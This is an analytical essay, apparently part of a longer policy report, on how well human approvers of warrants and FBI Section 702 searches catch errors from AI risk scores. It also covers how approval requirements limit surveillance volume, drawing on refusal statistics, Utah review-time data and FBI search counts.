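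"Whichever was better alone" is a demanding standard, and Vaccaro's team also found that people with AI did better on average than people without it. Still, the pattern matters for approval requirements. In the earlier example, 85% of the courier model's flags were wrong, and a competent analyst can probably improve on a tool like that. If only 5% of a later version's flags are wrong, the same analyst may discard more good leads than bad ones. Wilson and colleagues conclude that better models may lead to poorer outcomes when people use them.

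A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, has since tested this in a real court by randomly varying whether judges saw a risk score when they set bail. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed about 1,900 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) and found that the scores did not significantly improve the decisions. But the tool alone would have done worse than the judges, whether or not they saw its score. So the judges were not simply copying the score, which is more encouraging than Green's review would suggest. However, the experiment covered only one county and one fairly simple tool, and bail judges see the defendant and hear from a lawyer, while the commissioner in Marsh's case does neither.

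*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the most pessimistic recent account, argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. These agents carry out many steps on a user's behalf and occasionally stop to ask permission. The work is a position paper that reviews other people's findings and contains no new experiment. It describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents took an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

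The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated industrial system does, the less its operator practises the task, and the less ready she is to intervene when the system fails. Similarly, an analyst who has read only machine summaries for three years may no longer know what a good reading of raw call records looks like. Experts also tend to rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, and a judge reading a model's ranking is largely in that position.

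It is uncertain how far this applies to warrants. Mitchell and colleagues mainly describe users who supervise an agent doing their own work and want it to finish. A police superintendent who approves surveillance for her own unit is in a similar position, but a judicial commissioner gains nothing when an application succeeds. Like those users, though, the commissioner reviews one case after another, and if the last two hundred files were fine, she has little reason to expect a problem in the next one.

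### Two cases in which people caught errors

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 a software tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a glitch fed wrong data into the tool, so some of the scores it displayed were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners had done. They found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

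The screeners were real officials, and nobody had warned them about the fault. The study does not show that they were right about the children, because it treats the recalculated score as correct, and that score can also be wrong about a family. The screeners also missed some of the errors. But the result is hard to explain if they were merely deferring to the machine.

The screeners had some advantages over most approvers. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history in county records, so a high score for a family with nothing alarming in its records would look odd. The fault had affected the score but not everything else the screeners knew, so their errors differed from the machine's.

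European police units compare airline booking data with watchlists and sets of suspicious characteristics, and officers then review each match. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the EU's Court of Justice noted that in 2018 and 2019 officers found the automated match to be wrong for at least five in six of the people identified. The court took this as a sign of how unreliable the matching was, but it also suggests that officers caught many of the system's errors.

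The figure doesn't show how many errors the officers missed. Suppose the system flags 600 passengers, of whom 540 are of no interest, and officers discard 500 of those. They have caught 93% of the errors, an excellent rate by the standards of most experiments, but 40 of the 100 passengers they send on are still errors. When most flags are wrong, even a very good reviewer will pass on a large share of mistakes among the cases they approve.

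Some of these errors were probably easy to catch. If a booking matches a wanted man's name, an officer can compare dates of birth and dismiss the match within a minute. Errors in face matching can be harder to catch, because two people may look alike. Errors in Marsh's ranking are harder still, because an analyst who checks it will mostly look at the calls and journeys that produced it. She can catch a wrong number plate, but she is much less likely to notice that the model gives too much weight to night driving.

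The favourable and unfavourable findings are therefore compatible. People can catch a machine's error when it conflicts with something they know from another source, but they do poorly when the only evidence against the output is what the machine has already processed or left out. An approval requirement that gives the approver only the file makes errors hard for her to catch.

### How often approvers refuse

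Experiments on volunteers and call screeners are only indirect evidence about judges. The published evidence on actual approvers is mainly their refusal rates.

| Approver and period | Applications | Refused | Sent back, changed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| British judicial commissioners, interception, 2024 | 3,059 | 1 | No figure in the annual statistics |
| British judicial commissioners, equipment interference, 2024 | 3,036 | 8 | No figure in the annual statistics |
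| IPCO staff, communications data, 2024 | 320,539 | 65 | 29,129 returned for rework |
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2017 | 1,614 | 26 in full, 50 in part | 391 changed |
| Utah judges, first submissions, 2017–2020 | About 33,500 | 6.2% | 3.9% withdrawn by the officer |

The British commissioners refused 0.03% of interception warrants and 0.26% of warrants for equipment interference. They were slightly stricter about requests to keep material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality, and refused 3 of 144. But commissioners regularly ask for more information before they decide, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. If an agency responds by dropping half of its request, the request may still be counted only as an approval.

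A refusal count can greatly understate how closely applications are checked. In 2024, IPCO's staff rejected 65 applications for communications data, or about one in 5,000, but they returned 9% for more work, so they are clearly reading them. The most common reason, at 18% of those given, was that the applicant had not shown the request to be necessary. Proportionality accounted for 12% and accuracy for 8%.

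The trend is harder to interpret. IPCO says the returns illustrate its scrutiny, and also that the quality of applications has improved over the long term. If a high number is evidence of careful staff and a low number is evidence of careful applicants, no result would count against the system. IPCO calls the latest increase slight, but returns rose by 28% in a year, from 22,688 to 29,129, while decisions rose by only 8%. It suggests that the increase was partly due to more complex applications and a wider definition of communications data. Stricter staff or worse drafting could equally explain it.

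How often the American surveillance court appears to intervene depends on what is counted. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications by the Justice Department's count, again about 0.03%, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that the court had begun tracking changes to applications. Over three months, 24.4% of applications had changed substantially because of the court's questions or actions. The federal courts now publish their own statistics, which include such changes. In 2017 the court refused or altered 29% of applications in some way.

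In many cases, that probably reflected real scrutiny. But the court also approved four flawed applications to monitor Carter Page, three of them in January 2017 or later. The judges could question an order's scope or a weak argument, but they had no way to see what the FBI had left out. A court can therefore require many changes and still miss almost all errors that depend on missing facts.

The Dutch board has generally found a low single-digit percentage of requests unlawful each year, well above the British rate for interception. The board may be stricter, as its ruling on undisclosed hacking risks suggests. Dutch ministers may also send it weaker requests, or British agencies may fix more of theirs before the commissioner decides.

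### Three minutes per warrant in Utah

The most detailed study of how judges approve searches comes from Utah, where officers apply for search warrants through a statewide electronic system that records when a judge opens an application and when she decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these times to study 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers made between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges and magistrates reviewed them.

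The median review took three minutes, and judges decided one application in ten within a minute. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% in the end. Officers can revise and resubmit a failed request, and one warrant went through the system seventeen times. About 70% of the applications that did not succeed at first later did. Some of those had improved between attempts. But if an officer can resubmit a weak application until someone misses the problem, each attempt lowers the share of errors that approvers catch.

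A fast review is weak evidence that a judge didn't read the application closely, since some applications are simple. Many warrants are for suspected drunk drivers, for example, and those applications follow a template. De Figueiredo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without these warrants, resubmissions or near-copies of other applications, and the review times barely changed. In their preferred statistical model, every ten additional words in an application added about one second to the review. That is a pace of 600 words a minute, while most adults read about 240. They conclude that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the warrants they approved.

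They then looked more closely at 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, again leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The median review took 43 seconds. The facts alone, without the officer's qualifications and standard wording, had a median length of 438 words, which would take an ordinary reader nearly two minutes to read. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a request to enter a home at night without knocking, for which the officer had given almost 2,700 words of dense justification.

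To see whether haste led to mistakes, the researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and another 40 from the fastest group. Most seemed justified, but several were not. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA from both people in the car, but the application gave no facts to explain why DNA would help. In another, the officer filled in the form wrongly, and the judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that named no owner and authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The researchers think this did no harm in practice, but as written the warrant covered any phone of that description.

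The judges varied in how they handled applications, which suggests that approval was not purely a rubber stamp. Within a single district, some approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80%, and the slowest took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Former prosecutors were less likely than other judges to approve a warrant, which surprised the researchers. Several officers said in interviews that they had held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. This weakens the check further, because doubtful applications can end up with the judge least likely to question them.

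The researchers acknowledge that they could read only approved applications, because the text of the refused ones was unavailable. They also had no independent measure of how many applications deserved approval, so they could not say whether 98% was too high. They do not give an error rate for the files they read. KSL NewsRadio reported that the Utah Judiciary objected to inaccuracies in the article and problems with its methods. The judges also had many other urgent duties in the same week, including arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, and Utah has fewer judges per resident than the country as a whole.

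The times are still not reassuring, and they may overstate how long judges spent reading, since the clock kept running if a judge left the file open and did something else. Short reviews are also not unique to electronic systems. In an American study from 1985, researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings, and the median took two minutes and twelve seconds.

The Utah applications date from before officers could use language models to draft them. Officers had to write any supporting detail themselves, and careless ones often left visible gaps. A model can fill those gaps with fluent text in seconds. The DNA request would then probably include a paragraph on why DNA was necessary, giving the hasty judge one less reason to pause. Even the researchers who read the files at leisure could assess only whether the stated facts justified the search, not whether they were true.

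### Rubber stamps and careful applicants

A low refusal rate may mean that the approver signs whatever arrives, or that applicants send her only sound requests because they know she reads closely. In the second case the requirement is working very well, but most of its effect is unseen because it deters people from writing unsound applications in the first place.

The refusal rate alone cannot show how often applications are wrong or how often approvers catch the errors. If approvers reject only wrong applications, the refusal rate is e × d, the share of applications that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that approvers catch. Suppose 2% of applications are wrong and the approver catches 60% of them. Out of 1,000 applications, she refuses 12 and approves eight that are wrong. If half are wrong and she catches 2.4% of them, she still refuses 12 but approves 488 that are wrong.

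The most direct way to tell them apart would be for people outside the agency to check a random sample of approved applications against the underlying records, which would show how many bad ones had passed. If they also checked drafts that supervisors had stopped, they could see whether applicants were filtering their own work. The inspector general's review of 29 FBI surveillance applications came close to the first check, although it did not use a random sample.

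What police find in their searches also helps show whether the approvals were justified. If they find drugs in nine of every ten homes they search for drugs, the approvals probably rest on good evidence, while a rate of two in ten would be worrying. De Figueiredo and colleagues plan to study this with Utah's records of what officers seized. This method works less well for covert surveillance, because agencies often never learn whether a target was innocent.

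Comparing approvers' refusal rates can also help if applications are assigned at random. If two judges receive similar applications and one refuses a fifth while the other refuses none, at least one of them is getting many decisions wrong. In Utah, the officers' habit of waiting for a particular judge makes this comparison unreliable. An agency could easily fix that by assigning applications at random, and could then publish the range of refusal rates without names.

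Careful applicants may also make the approver's task harder. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues modelled a task on airport baggage screening, asking people to find tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. Reading applications is a different skill, but as applicants send fewer bad applications, the approver may similarly come to expect none and catch a smaller share of those that remain. She would then be useful mainly as a deterrent, and only while applicants believe she reads their applications.

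### Measures with some evidence behind them

One tested remedy is to have people form a view before they see the machine's answer. People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision first, which Mitchell and colleagues call anchoring. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues with 199 people, compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made users think first, for example by having them decide before the advice appeared. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than the explanations did. Users liked them least, which may be why few products include them.

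Recording a view before seeing the AI's advice can also lead people to reject good advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded their own view first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. So this order makes people more independent, but not necessarily better judges of the advice. It still seems worthwhile for a power as intrusive as interception. The commissioner could read about Marsh's two calls and six nights near the port, write down whether that would justify a tap, and only then see that he ranked ninth. She would at least learn how much of her decision rested on the ranking.

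The practice of planting test cases comes from airport security. Screening software inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then shows the screener whether she found it. This keeps screeners alert and lets managers measure each person's performance. Wolfe's group later found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses in the ordinary work that followed, though false alarms rose.

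The equivalent for warrants would be an application about an invented person, with a known flaw such as a caution described as a conviction. A mistaken approval would do no harm because there would be no real phone to tap. Of these methods, only this one would measure d directly, and it could do so separately for different kinds of error. No surveillance authority is publicly known to test its judges this way. Judges may well resent it, although a commissioner who spots only a third of the flaws would surely want to know. The test would also be worthless if judges could recognise the planted files.

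There is also some evidence for requiring approvers to write down their reasons for agreeing. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran another cockpit experiment and told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Making students accountable for something else, such as response speed, did not have this effect. An office that judges its staff mainly by how fast they clear applications may therefore get faster approvals without catching more errors.

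At present, refusing a request often takes more effort than approving it. A British commissioner, for example, must explain a refusal in writing, while an approval takes less work. In Utah, after new data on review times appeared, some groups proposed that judges should have to explain in writing why they approved a warrant (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019), but the proposal is not evidence that such a requirement would work. Judges could fall into using standard wording. A study of nearly 250 drug warrants issued in San Diego in 1998 found that officers' statements of probable cause tended to be boilerplate. An approver could also use a language model to produce fluent reasons without reading the file. Reasons would be harder to fake if the commissioner had to name the one fact without which she would have refused, and the record that supports it.

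de Figueiredo and colleagues favour random audits. Another judge might review every decision a colleague makes in a given hour, or a group that includes defence lawyers might go through a selection of her past approvals. They also found that judges were shocked to hear that any review took less than a minute, so simply showing judges their own times might change some habits. Nobody has tested these ideas on warrants. The supporting evidence comes from elsewhere, mainly from studies of taxpayers. One of the best field experiments on officials took place in Indonesia, where Benjamin Olken varied the chance that government auditors would examine village road projects. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), he found that raising it from 4% to certainty cut unexplained spending by about eight percentage points. That is a substantial effect, though hiding money is a different failing from reading too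 quickly.

An auditor who reads only the file will miss most of what the approver missed, so she also needs the call records, the model's output and the documents that nobody cited. Checking all of this makes each audit slow, but a small sample can't rule out a substantial error rate. If auditors examined 30 of Britain's 3,058 interception warrants from 2024 and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious error could still be as high as about 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to examine about 300 warrants and find no serious errors.

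## How approval limits the number of actions

An approval requirement can protect people even if the approver never refuses anything, because asking takes work. The invented FBI agent from earlier suspects that a broker in Dubai buys parts from Dana Reyes, the machine-shop owner in Ohio. She will probably search for Reyes's messages on a hunch if she only has to type an address, but she may not bother if she has to fill in a form, explain her reasons and wait for a lawyer.

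This protection comes from the agent's time, the delay, the approver's time and the agent's fear of getting into trouble over a bad request. AI does not affect these equally. A language model can write the agent's reasons in seconds, but a lawyer still has to read them. As requests take less time to write, the number of actions depends more on how many hours the approvers have and how little time they are willing to spend on each case.

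### The FBI's rules and its search counts

The best evidence comes from the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data, which the government collects by targeting foreigners abroad. In June and August 2021, the FBI changed its search systems to exclude this data unless the user opted in. The systems had previously included it by default so that agents would not miss a threat. In June 2021, the FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for any batch job of 100 or more searches. A batch job runs many searches at once, such as one for every number in a terrorist's phone, on a single justification.

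In March 2022 the FBI began requiring agents to get the deputy director's approval before searching for a politician, a political organisation or a journalist, and a lawyer's approval before searching for a prominent religious figure. In September 2023 it extended the requirement for a lawyer's approval to batches of searches of any size, and made agents write down their reasons before searching for an American. The statute of April 2024 then required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every such search in advance, except where the search might help avert a threat of death or serious injury. The FBI has let only lawyers give this approval.

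| Year to November | New rules | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Before these rules | 852,894 |
| 2021 | Opt-in; lawyers approve large batches | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | Approval of sensitive searches | 119,383 |
| 2023 | Lawyers approve all batches; written reasons first | 57,094 |
| 2024 | Approval of every search for an American | 5,518 |
| 2025 | No major new rule | 7,413 |

The counts up to 2024 appear in the review by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The 2025 count appears in the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog designed to have five members from both parties. When PCLOB published the report in April 2026, its only member was Beth A. Williams, a Republican. The Trump administration had dismissed the Democratic members, and Tuccille (2026),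 in *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702*, described the board as in limbo while the courts considered the dismissals. The report is therefore the work of PCLOB's staff, and no quorum of members voted on it. Its counts match other official publications, but its favourable judgement of the reforms has less authority than a full board's would.

### Why the number fell

The yearly total fell by 94% between 2022 and 2025, but the dates don't support attributing the whole decline to approval.

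The 2021 spike is the least useful part of the record. Almost all of the searches in the first half of that year came from several large batches run by one person, who was looking for possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat to infrastructure, so the total would have fallen sharply once that work ended, whatever the rules were. PCLOB gives 3,171,012 searches for the first half and 223,041 for the second, a fall of 93%. (The first figure exceeds the full-year total in the table, probably because the table leaves out repeated searches.)

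Comparing 2020 with 2022 avoids the spike and still shows an 86% fall. Ordinary searches needed no approval in either year, so the changed default probably explains most of the fall. In April 2022 the surveillance court also called the opt-in change the only apparent explanation for a steep drop during 2021. Many agents had been searching Section 702 data without meaning to, and they stopped when the system no longer searched it by default.

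Most of the fall from 57,094 searches to 5,518 must have come before every search needed approval, so it is less clear evidence of approval's effect than the statute's timing suggests. In the year to November 2023, the FBI ran about 156 of these searches a day. At that pace, it would have run about 22,000 more by 20 April 2024, when the statute became law. It ran only a quarter of that number in the whole of the following year.

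Two earlier changes, including the September 2023 rules, are more likely causes. The number of approved batches, each of which can add hundreds of searches, fell from 170 in the year ending February 2023 to nine in the year ending August 2024. FBI witnesses told the inspector general that the approval rule caused at least some of that decline. For other searches, the new burden was writing down specific facts first, which is also most of the work of applying for approval.

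The other possible explanation is fear of discipline. In June 2023 the FBI introduced penalties for careless searches, starting with suspended access and retraining. By November 2024 it had judged more than 800 cases and found negligence in only six. Employees nevertheless talked about "FISA jail", and an agent could lose access to the data for months while waiting for a decision. The audits probably made employees more reluctant to search, because from April 2024 they covered every labelled search rather than a sample.

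The FBI's searches probably fell more because of its own rules than because it had less need to search. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together ran 65% more searches for Americans in 2025 than in 2022, up from 4,684 to 7,724. The comparison is rough because their work differs from the FBI's.

The recorded fall in searches may also overstate the real one, because the filter tools let agents reach the same messages without recording a search. PCLOB considers the privacy risk from the filter minimal, since its results were nearly always part of what the agent had already retrieved. But the filter had existed since 2014, and agents had more reason to use it as ordinary searches became more work.

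Changing the default removed a great many accidental searches, and extra work and fear of discipline then removed many deliberate ones. Approval of every search came last and may mainly have kept the number low, so the record does not support crediting approval with the whole 94% drop. The extra work may deter fewer searches where AI is used, because a language model can take over the task of writing down reasons.

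### Batches, sensitive searches and the rise in 2025

In 2025 the total rose by a third, with every approval rule still in force. The Record reported that the FBI's letter to Congress did not explain the increase, and a spokesperson declined to comment. After reconfiguring the filter in 2025, the FBI began counting each use of it as a search, which may be one reason for the increase.

Batches probably contributed too. The FBI ran 673 searches in batches in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025. It told PCLOB that agents may have become more familiar with the rules, that operational activity had increased, and that it had more material to find for disclosure in court cases. The last reason is fairly benign, since prosecutors must give defendants certain evidence. The statute now allows searches solely for evidence of a crime only in emergencies and for purposes like such disclosure. These searches rose from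 114 to 1,081, although the second number may include repeats.

Approval seems to have greatly reduced improper batch searches. From 2019 to 2021, Justice Department reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches from batch jobs. One batch covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and another covered people arrested during the protests of summer 2020. Since September 2023, when lawyers began approving every batch, reviewers have found only two batch searches that failed the legal standard. A lawyer who stops one bad batch can prevent thousands of bad searches, so an approver's time probably achieves the most when spent reviewing batches.

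Sensitive searches, which are searches for politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organisations, rose much faster than the total, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. They rose even though many of them need approval from the FBI's second-highest official and requests could take weeks or months. The FBI told PCLOB that it had not formally studied the rise, but thought it likely that agents had a "significant operational need" and understood the rules better.

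The approver also changed. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, read each request in detail and turned down several, partly because the FBI could get the information by less intrusive means. Dan Bongino took over in March 2025. One witness told the inspector general that Bongino seemed at first to take a similar approach, but Bongino himself declined to be interviewed. Nobody can compare how often the two men refused, because the FBI does not track the requests its deputy director turns down.

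### Searches that nobody runs

A limit that works by making people tired of asking will also deter some good requests. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses were very concerned that agents were skipping searches they should run and might miss a threat. They blamed the form, the written reasons, repeated audits and fear of punishment. One phrase that came up was "juice is not worth the squeeze". Many searches find nothing, which makes the effort harder to justify. According to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, fewer than four in ten searches for Americans return any Section 702 data.

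The evidence for this concern is thin. None of the interviewees who ran searches admitted to being reluctant, although they had heard that colleagues were. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied why the number of searches fell. One field office has required a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search since June 2023, even searches for foreigners. Staff there told the inspector general that the lawyers were not overburdened and that agents liked having "top cover", because a lawyer had agreed to the search before any auditor questioned it.

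A rough calculation still suggests that the deterrent was not very selective. In 2022, reviewers found that 3.1% of the FBI searches they examined failed the legal standard. If that share applied to all 119,383 searches for Americans, about 3,700 were improper. By 2025, the yearly number had fallen by almost 112,000, so even if every improper search was eliminated, at least 108,000 of the eliminated searches would have been lawful. The sample also included searches for foreigners, so the true share for Americans may have been different, but only a much higher share would change the conclusion.

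Whether this is a loss depends on what those searches were for. A lawful search can still be pointless, and skipping it spares an American some intrusion without losing anything useful. Other searches protect the person named. In 2025 the FBI ran 786 searches for Americans as possible victims, for example of hacking, and the huge batches of 2021 had a similar purpose. Reyes might resent a search that treats her as a suspect and welcome one that finds hackers inside her company's network, but the form takes equally long for both.

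Deterring searches can also lead staff to intrude on privacy in other ways. Justice Department officials told PCLOB of anecdotal evidence that FBI staff may be reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. An agent who does that to avoid a form may read dozens of Americans' messages while looking for one person's, and the count of searches will not include any of this reading.

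### Stop and search in Britain

Section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a British police power, offers a comparison that doesn't involve computers. It lets a police officer authorise searches for weapons across an area for a limited time, during which other officers there can search people without suspecting them individually. For years an inspector, a fairly junior manager, could give this authorisation. In August 2014 the Home Office introduced a voluntary scheme that raised the required rank to assistant chief constable or its London equivalent. The Home Office lowered it to inspector again in 2019, first in seven forces and then across England and Wales.

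| Year to March | Searches (approximate) | Rank required |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 47,000 | Inspector |
| 2013 | 5,300 | Inspector |
| 2014 | 4,000 | Inspector |
| 2015 | 1,100 | Raised in August 2014 |
| 2016 | 970 | Assistant chief constable |
| 2017 | 630 | Assistant chief constable |
| 2018 | 2,500 | Assistant chief constable |
| 2019 | 13,200 | Assistant chief constable |
| 2020 | 18,100 | Lowered during 2019 |
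| 2021 | 9,200 | Inspector |
| 2022 | 4,300 | Inspector |
| 2023 | 4,300 | Inspector |

The Home Office figures are limited evidence that having fewer people who can approve an action reduces the number of actions. Searches fell by almost three-quarters in the year the rank required to approve them went up, and rose by more than a third in the year after it came down. But searches had already fallen from a peak of about 150,000 in the year to March 2009. The largest drop came in 2012, when the Metropolitan Police in London cut back its use of the power after years of criticism that it was used mostly on young black men.

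The later rise also does not fit the idea that requiring a higher rank reduces searches. Searches increased twentyfold between 2017 and 2019, while the higher rank was still required, because knife crime was rising and politicians wanted a response. They then fell while a lower rank was enough, at first during the pandemic. The 2014 scheme also required officers to believe that serious violence *would* happen, not just that it *might*, and limited the first authorisation to 15 hours. Nobody can separate the effect of the rank from these other factors.

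Requiring approval from a higher-ranking officer probably helped keep the number of searches low while senior officers also wanted it low. It did little once they wanted more searches, since one approval can cover hundreds of people in an area. The scheme was also voluntary, so the home secretary could relax it without a vote in Parliament. The FBI's approval rule for searches is harder to undo because Congress put it in a statute.

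### How much time each request gets

If approvers have H hours a year and spend t hours on each request, they can decide at most H ÷ t requests a year. For example, if 55 lawyers each spent ten hours a month on approvals, they would have 6,600 hours a year. This total is illustrative and does not come from the FBI.

| Requests | When the FBI ran this many | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 7,413 | 2025 | 53 minutes |
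| 57,094 | 2023 | 7 minutes |
| 119,383 | 2022 | 3 minutes |
| 3,171,012 | First half of 2021 | 7.5 seconds |

In 53 minutes, a lawyer can read the agent's reasons, open a few of the records behind them and call the agent with a question. In three minutes she can read only the form, and in 7.5 seconds only the name.

Approval limits the number of actions only if approvers must spend a minimum amount of time on each request. If the lawyers are willing to decide each request in seven seconds, the same 6,600 hours are enough for more than three million searches.

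India seems to have come close to this point without AI. A freedom-of-information request by the Software Freedom Law Centre, a legal group in Delhi, found that the central government issued 7,500 to 9,000 telephone interception orders a month. The rules made one senior civil servant, the home secretary, responsible for them. If he had spent eight hours of every working day on nothing else, he would have had 67 to 81 seconds for each order. In 2018, a government-appointed committee on data protection noted that the officials who reviewed these orders afterwards met once every two months and faced the unrealistic task of reviewing 15,000 to 18,000 orders at each meeting.

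These orders let the government listen to people's calls, which is far more intrusive than searching messages it already holds. The Indian requirement makes a specific person responsible, but it does not make interception rare.

### When AI multiplies the requests

The FBI's internal auditors commissioned a "Query Assistant" that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and explains why it might break the rules. The developers were also exploring machine learning to help agents write their justifications. Over time, the tool seems more likely to encourage searches than to deter them, because an agent with a ready-made justification and a "low risk" rating has little reason to hold back. Some witnesses, however, feared that it would discourage agents from searching even more.

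Suppose tools like this raise the number of requests tenfold, to about 74,000 a year, while the lawyers still have 6,600 hours. If they still spend 53 minutes on each request, they will give proper attention to those they review, but they will decide the same 7,400 as before and have a nine-year backlog by the end of the first year. Someone then has to choose which requests go first, and if a model sets the order, it largely determines whom the FBI looks at. Agents would also be tempted to call more of their searches emergencies, as some British authorities did with their priority category for communications data.

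The lawyers could instead spend five minutes on each request. There would be ten times as many searches, and each one would still have a lawyer's approval. This is probably the most likely outcome because nobody has to announce it or pay for it, and the published statistics would still show that lawyers had approved every search.

Hiring more approvers preserves the time for each case but gives up the limit on the number of actions. The original 6,600 hours amount to about four full-time lawyers, so a tenfold increase would need about 40, a trivial expense for an agency with a budget of more than $10 billion. Finding good approvers may be harder than paying them. The lawyers at FBI headquarters said they had too few people to approve every search for an American, and the bureau considered letting trained supervisors approve some of them, before Bongino decided against it for the time being.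 A bill that the House passed in April 2026 would require by law that lawyers give the approval, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The Senate voted against taking it up.

Agents could also bundle their requests. In the year to November 2024, the FBI ran 673 searches in 13 batches, or about 52 per batch. A lawyer who spends 53 minutes on a batch of that size has about a minute per person. In practice, she will mostly consider the reason they share, such as having their numbers in the same terrorist's phone. This works well if the reason is good and applies to everyone, but she may miss someone it doesn't fit, such as a plumber whose number is in the phone.

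The FBI has a rule to discourage careless bundling of searches. Each search in a batch must meet the legal standard on its own, and if two out of fifty fail, reviewers count all fifty as violations. This gives the agent and the lawyer a reason to remove any search that may not meet the standard. The rule would be harder to apply to a list produced by a model, where the shared reason for the searches may be a score that neither the agent nor the lawyer can explain.

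### The case for deliberate inefficiency

Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and colleagues argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that governments should deliberately preserve some inefficiency when police automate their work, so that people still have to spend effort on each case. Legislators write many laws assuming that police will catch only some offenders and will use discretion. If machines can detect and punish every breach, the same law becomes much harsher without any vote to change it.

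In an experiment, the same group gave 52 programmers the speed records of a car on an hour-long commute and asked each to write software that would issue speeding tickets. Some programs issued none, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. No traffic officer would issue a ticket for every reading, and the law had relied partly on officers' limited time and patience to keep the number of tickets down.

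The same reasoning applies to surveillance. In *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical, because following someone for weeks was difficult and expensive. The researchers Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani later estimated that covert pursuit with a team of cars cost about $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker used for four weeks cost 36 cents an hour. An approval requirement restores some of the practical limits that technology has removed. It also makes officials rank their suspicions, since they can pursue only some of them.

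The main reply is that delay can cost lives. Intelligence officials have long opposed a warrant requirement for Section 702 searches because it would slow down national security investigations (Nextgov's *DOJ watchdog to review FBI data retrieval uses under contested spying authority* (2025)). The fairest example for their argument is the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom agents in Minnesota arrested in August 2001 after a flight school became suspicious of him. The agents wanted to search his laptop, but FBI headquarters thought the evidence linking him to a foreign power was too weak for an application to the surveillance court, so no judge ever received a request. Agents searched the laptop only after the attacks of 11 September. It is uncertain whether an earlier search would have exposed the plot, but the case shows how an approval requirement can stop a reasonable request before it reaches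 the approver.

Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, drew a different lesson from 2001 in testimony to the Senate. She cited the 9/11 Commission's finding that the agencies already had ample intelligence about the planned attacks but failed to share it and act on it. On that view, more searches would only have added to the information that nobody was reading properly. Both accounts can be right, since an agency may miss a threat because it could not search for it or because it had too much information to review. AI somewhat weakens Goitein's argument, because having more information is less of a handicap if a model can read all of it.

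Emergency exceptions partly address the objection about delay. An agent who reasonably believes that a search could help save a life can run it before getting approval. But the exception helps only if she already knows that the matter is urgent, and the agents in Minnesota did not know what Moussaoui's arrest meant. The harder objection is that inefficiency is a crude way to limit searches. A form that takes an hour discourages a lazy agent with a strong case more than an obsessive agent with a weak one. A leader who wants mass surveillance can order staff to fill in the forms, or have a model do it.

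A government that wants to limit the number of actions can also set the limit directly. In France the prime minister caps how many phone taps the intelligence services may run at the same time, so a service that has used up its share must end one tap before starting another. Services therefore have to compare their targets with each other. Filling in a form does not require this, and faster paperwork cannot raise the total. The cap rose from 2,700 in 2015 to 3,800 by 2020, so pressure can still raise it, but a prime minister had to decide on each increase, and the oversight commission published the new number.

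## Approving a whole system instead of each case

France can cap phone taps because every tap has a target. That kind of cap doesn't work for a program that scans millions of connection records for a suspicious pattern, because nobody knows whom the program will find until it has run. Lawmakers who want to allow such a program have someone approve the program itself. For example, a court approves the Section 702 procedures each year. A rule requiring the National Crime Agency to get permission for its courier model before the model ranked Peter Marsh ninth would work the same way.

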